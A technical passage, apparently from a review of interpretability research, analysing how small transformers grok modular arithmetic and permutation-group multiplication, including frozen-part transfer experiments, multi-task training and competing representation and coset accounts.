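Putting the residues in the wrong order hid the structure of multiplication in the spectrum, but late in training a wrong order may hide very little. In the networks that Sivasankar trained on six finite groups, most neurons had nearly the same activity pattern by the end. A layer like this looks organised in any order, and the average score for random orders rose to between 0.47 and 0.63, where 1 means full agreement. Comparisons between bases are therefore more informative earlier in training.

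Comparing a network's weights with an explicit formula is a good test only if the formula is the right one for the task. Networks trained on subtraction or (x+y)² would fail Gromov's phase test for addition, even if they followed their own formulas perfectly.

A removal test can delete the named frequencies, which should ruin the predictions, or delete everything else, which should leave them intact. The addition network passes both tests. The subtraction network of Furuta and colleagues passes only the first, because its key frequencies are not enough on their own. They also found several non-key frequencies in the subtraction network whose removal damaged its predictions, but none in the addition network.

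Their other figures suggest that the parts of the subtraction scores compensate for each other. (This is a deduction, as are all explanations and predictions in this section without a named source.) Guessing among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.57. In the addition network, the non-key frequencies alone give 4.58, so they hold no useful information. In the subtraction network they give 7.74, and the remainder that no frequency accounts for gives 21.8. Losses this far above guessing mean that these parts strongly favour wrong answers, and that the rest of the scores must normally cancel them out. Removing one part can therefore raise the loss by leaving another uncancelled, even if the removed part holds little information about the answer.

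Repeating an experiment with other primes can expose a false success. Furuta and colleagues' transformers grokked x³+xy modulo 97 at a training fraction of 0.9, but failed at the same fraction modulo 59 and 113. They found this surprising, since 59 gives a smaller table. The transformers could have succeeded modulo 97 by recalling the answers of partner inputs that share the same answer. These partners depend on cube roots of 1 other than 1 itself, which exist modulo p only if p−1 is divisible by 3. Of the three primes, only 97 meets this condition. If recall is the explanation, transformers trained the same way should succeed modulo 103 and fail modulo 101.

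### Reusing frozen parts

Furuta and colleagues also compared mechanisms by transferring trained parts between networks. They trained a transformer on one operation until it grokked, froze either its embedding or its body, and trained the remaining parts from scratch on another operation. The body is the attention layer and the neurons, which sit between the embedding and the final output table. Both training runs used the same random seed.

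| Frozen part | Reused for addition | Reused for subtraction | Reused for multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition embedding | – | helps | fails |
| Subtraction embedding | helps | – | fails |
| Multiplication embedding | fails | fails | – |
| Addition body | – | fails | helps |
| Subtraction body | fails | fails | fails |
| Multiplication body | helps | fails | – |

The embedding results are expected, because addition and subtraction need the same waves in x, while multiplication needs waves in log x. A linear map from an embedding with five additive frequencies can reproduce at most 21% of the energy of a wave in log x, and about 10% on average.

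An embedding trained on addition is worse for multiplication than a random one, since Furuta and colleagues' transformers grokked even with frozen random embeddings. This makes sense because 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, so a linear map can give each residue any label the task requires. After the embedding is trained on addition, a linear map can no longer do this.

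Relabelling also predicts that addition and multiplication can share a body. The new embedding places x at the angle 2πk·log x/96, the body adds angles as before, and the new output table converts the sum of the logarithms back into a residue. 0 has no logarithm, but its vector can in principle carry a distinctive component that bypasses the neurons and makes the output table return 0.

The change in cycle length from 97 to 96 should matter little in this direction. The angle-sum identities hold for all angles, and every position on a circle of 96 lies within 1.9° of a position on a circle of 97, so a body trained on addition has already processed nearly the same angles at each frequency.

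The prediction is weaker for a multiplication body reused for addition. Because 97 is prime, every nonzero additive frequency has 97 positions on its circle. Multiplication uses logarithms modulo 96, where frequency 48 has only two positions and frequency 32 only three, so neurons tuned to these frequencies may have learned nothing about the angles in between. Furuta and colleagues report that the transfer works in this direction too, but they don't list the logarithmic frequencies of their multiplication bodies, so readers can't check whether bodies that use frequencies with few positions transfer less well.

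They tried the same frozen parts on other operations. The next table gives the lowest training fraction at which the network grokked; a cross means it never did.

| Operation | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition body | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication body | Subtraction body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x+y | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | × | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2x−y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | × | 0.3 | 0.5 |
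| xy+y | 0.5 | × | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| x²−y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | × | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| x²−y² | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (x+y)³ | 0.3 | 0.3 | × | × | × | × |
| x²+xy+y² | 0.8 | 0.9 | × | 0.7 | × | × |

The first four rows are the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Each operation in them is addition with relabelled inputs, and the addition and multiplication bodies both learned each operation from less data than a new network needed. The two bodies are interchangeable for these operations, even though the addition body learned to add numbers and the multiplication body learned to add logarithms.

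Other results fit less well. For 2x+y, a shared embedding should need pairs of frequencies k and 2k, which five randomly chosen frequencies rarely include, but the frozen addition embedding still helped. The body may double the frequencies itself. The failures on (x+y)³ are also unexpected, since only the answers need relabelling. The frozen bodies may carry too few frequencies. Every nonzero cube modulo 97 has three cube roots, so a wrong answer can score highly by accident through any of them, and the network may need more frequencies to separate it from the right answer.

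### Why a failed transfer proves little

The addition body learned 2x−y from 30% of the pairs but could not learn x−y at all. Input order can't be the obstacle, because a body that treated both inputs alike would also fail on 2x−y. The multiplication body shows the same pattern. Both bodies also failed on (x−y)², and relabelling doesn't explain these results.

Such failures are weak evidence that subtraction uses a significantly different algorithm from addition, though Furuta and colleagues inferred this from them. In their control experiment, a frozen body trained on subtraction could not relearn subtraction in any of three seeds. A perfect solution existed, because the original embedding and output table solve the task with that body, but training did not find them or anything equivalent.

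The frozen subtraction body could also still subtract. It learned x²−y² from 40% of the pairs, a task it can solve if the new embedding gives each x the vector that x² had in the original network. So whether a transfer succeeds depends on both what the frozen part computes and how easily training can fit new parts to it. A success shows that the frozen part is usable for the new task, but a failure could come from either what it computes or the difficulty of fitting new parts to it.

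One way to separate the causes would be to add noise to the original embedding and output table, then retrain them around the frozen body. If the network recovers subtraction after small amounts of noise but not after large ones, the problem is that training fails to find a working embedding and output table when it starts too far from the original ones.

### Training on several operations at once

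A network trained on several operations could use one mechanism for all of them. Furuta and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. The network grokked all three, but it needed more than the 30% of pairs that was enough for each operation alone. Accuracy rose most slowly for multiplication. The trained embedding had both the tall peaks of addition and the cosine-biased background of multiplication, which suggests that it held two sets of labels at once.

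Training the transformer on x²+xy+y² together with x²+y² and (x+y)² helped it generalise on x²+xy+y², the harder polynomial. When trained on x²+xy+y² alone, it got 34% of test pairs right at a training fraction of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 74% at 0.7. Recalling the answer to (y, x) when tested on (x, y) would give about 30%, 50% and 70%, so the network had probably learned little beyond the symmetry between x and y. It had not learned that changing the sign of both inputs leaves the answer the same, because recall would then have given 97% at 0.7. Its success at 0.8 is therefore harder to attribute to recall than Gromov's 97% at 0.73.

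It is unclear how the easier polynomials help. The hard one is half their sum, but a one-layer transformer can't simply average two finished answers, because those answers first appear at the output of its only layer of neurons. The easier tasks may instead give the embedding useful waves in x and x². In other mixtures, adding (x+y)³ raised test accuracy on x³+xy and x³+xy²+y, but it levelled off below 100%.

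Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained some two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication and others on these two plus x²+y², with a separate output table for each operation. When trained on half of the pairs with a weight decay of 1, the two-operation networks took about 13,000 steps to grok. Xu's similar networks grokked a single operation four to five times faster, so sharing a network did not speed up learning.

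The two operations grokked only about 200 steps apart, which could be due to a shared mechanism or to weight decay. When Xu reduced weight decay to 0.1, both operations grokked after about 98,000 steps, still within 1% of each other. If weight decay has to remove the memorised answers before either operation generalises, the two will grok at about the same time even if they share nothing else.

Xu also found that the output tables were almost orthogonal, with cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.008 in the networks trained on three operations, and concluded that the operations have geometrically separate readouts. Two random tables of this size typically have a similarity of about ±0.009. But the similarities would also be near zero if the operations used the same table with the answers relabelled, because reordering a table's rows removes most of its similarity to the original. Comparing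 the tables after sorting the multiplication answers by logarithm would be a better test.

Xu (2026) looks for shared frequencies directly in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*. Xu finds the directions in which training changes the attention weights most, moves the trained network slightly along each one, and records how much its internal state changes for each input pair. For addition, up to 40% of the variation across answers was at a single frequency, whereas an even spread would put about 2% at each. For multiplication, the figure was up to 32%, but only when the answers were ordered by discrete logarithm.

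The method found no such concentration for x²+y², even with squared inputs, where relabelling should produce waves. This is weak evidence against relabelling, because the method also failed on subtraction. The leading directions for subtraction were no more concentrated than the others, although Furuta and colleagues saw clear additive waves in the embedding.

In a network trained on all three operations, the share of frequency 26 in x²+y² rose from 9% to 20%. Frequency 26 was also prominent in the addition network, and Xu interprets the match as x²+y² reusing addition. Since frequencies vary between runs, this interpretation requires the joint network to use frequency 26 for addition too. The timing also fits this interpretation poorly, since Xu's earlier paper reports that addition grokked last in this network, at step 30,500, after multiplication at 17,900 and x²+y² at 24,800. However,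 the later paper lists the same three numbers in an order that puts addition first.

Xu also argues that the network might combine addition with multiplication, since x²+y² equals (x+y)² − 2xy. Adding products of additive and logarithmic waves to a statistical model raised the explained variance for x²+y² from 0.04 to 0.16. But it also raised the figures for addition and multiplication by about 0.1, so the gain is not specific to x²+y².

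### Permutation groups

Permutations are a useful comparison because relabelling can't turn combining them into addition. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and applying one after another gives one of the same 120. As in a modular addition table, every answer appears once in each row and column. But unlike in addition, swapping the order of two permutations usually changes the result.

Suppose that relabelling could turn this operation into addition modulo 120, so that xy = h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)). There are as many answers as sums, so h must be one-to-one. Let e be the permutation that changes nothing. Setting y = e gives h⁻¹(x) = g₁(x) + g₂(e), and setting x = e gives h⁻¹(y) = g₁(e) + g₂(y). Therefore

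h⁻¹(xy) = h⁻¹(x) + h⁻¹(y) − g₁(e) − g₂(e).

The right side stays the same when x and y trade places, so xy would always equal yx, which is false.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks nonetheless solve such tasks with a generalised form of the addition mechanism. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which always happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm reduces to the familiar one for addition.

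In the main network for five objects, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Across 50 seeds, networks differed in which representations they learned and how many.

Chughtai and colleagues also tested seven groups, including addition modulo 118. The even modulus makes this case relevant to multiplication, where the logarithms add modulo p−1, which is also even. The embeddings fitted about as well as they did for addition modulo 113. But when the removal test kept only the predicted parts, the transformers' average loss rose from below 0.000001 to 0.02 modulo 113 and 0.26 modulo 118. These are averages over four runs, so a single bad run could account for much of the increase.

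Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks use subgroups, which are sets of permutations closed under combination, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. Each input contributes a number to a neuron, and that number depends only on the input's coset. In a typical neuron, the two inputs' numbers cancel if and only if the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular position. With five objects and five positions, the 25 such facts together identify the answer.

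Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Both predict sparse spectra, because functions that are constant on cosets also concentrate on a few representations. Both also predict that removing the relevant neurons or directions destroys performance, so a successful ablation can't distinguish two mechanisms that depend on the same parts of the network.

Stander and colleagues ran a more specific test of their account by altering 128 networks in ways for which it makes definite predictions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². They argue that the representation account doesn't predict this improvement. But the replacement alone is weak evidence against that account, because the addition network of He and colleagues also kept perfect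 accuracy after it, and the wave account is well supported for that network.

The coset values are stronger evidence. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over the whole group, and most were almost constant on each coset. It is not obvious why multiplying representation matrices would produce this pattern.

This dispute doesn't arise for addition modulo a prime, because the only subgroups are 0 alone and the full set. It could arise for multiplication. In Nguyen's network modulo 113, a wave of frequency 56 in the logarithm takes one value on squares and another on non-squares, so it is also constant on the cosets of the subgroup of squares. A wave of frequency 8 takes at most 14 values and is constant on the cosets of the subgroup with 8 elements, because 8 divides 112. Neurons at these two frequencies therefore fit both descriptions. A wave of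 frequency 47 is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element, because 47 shares no factor with 112.
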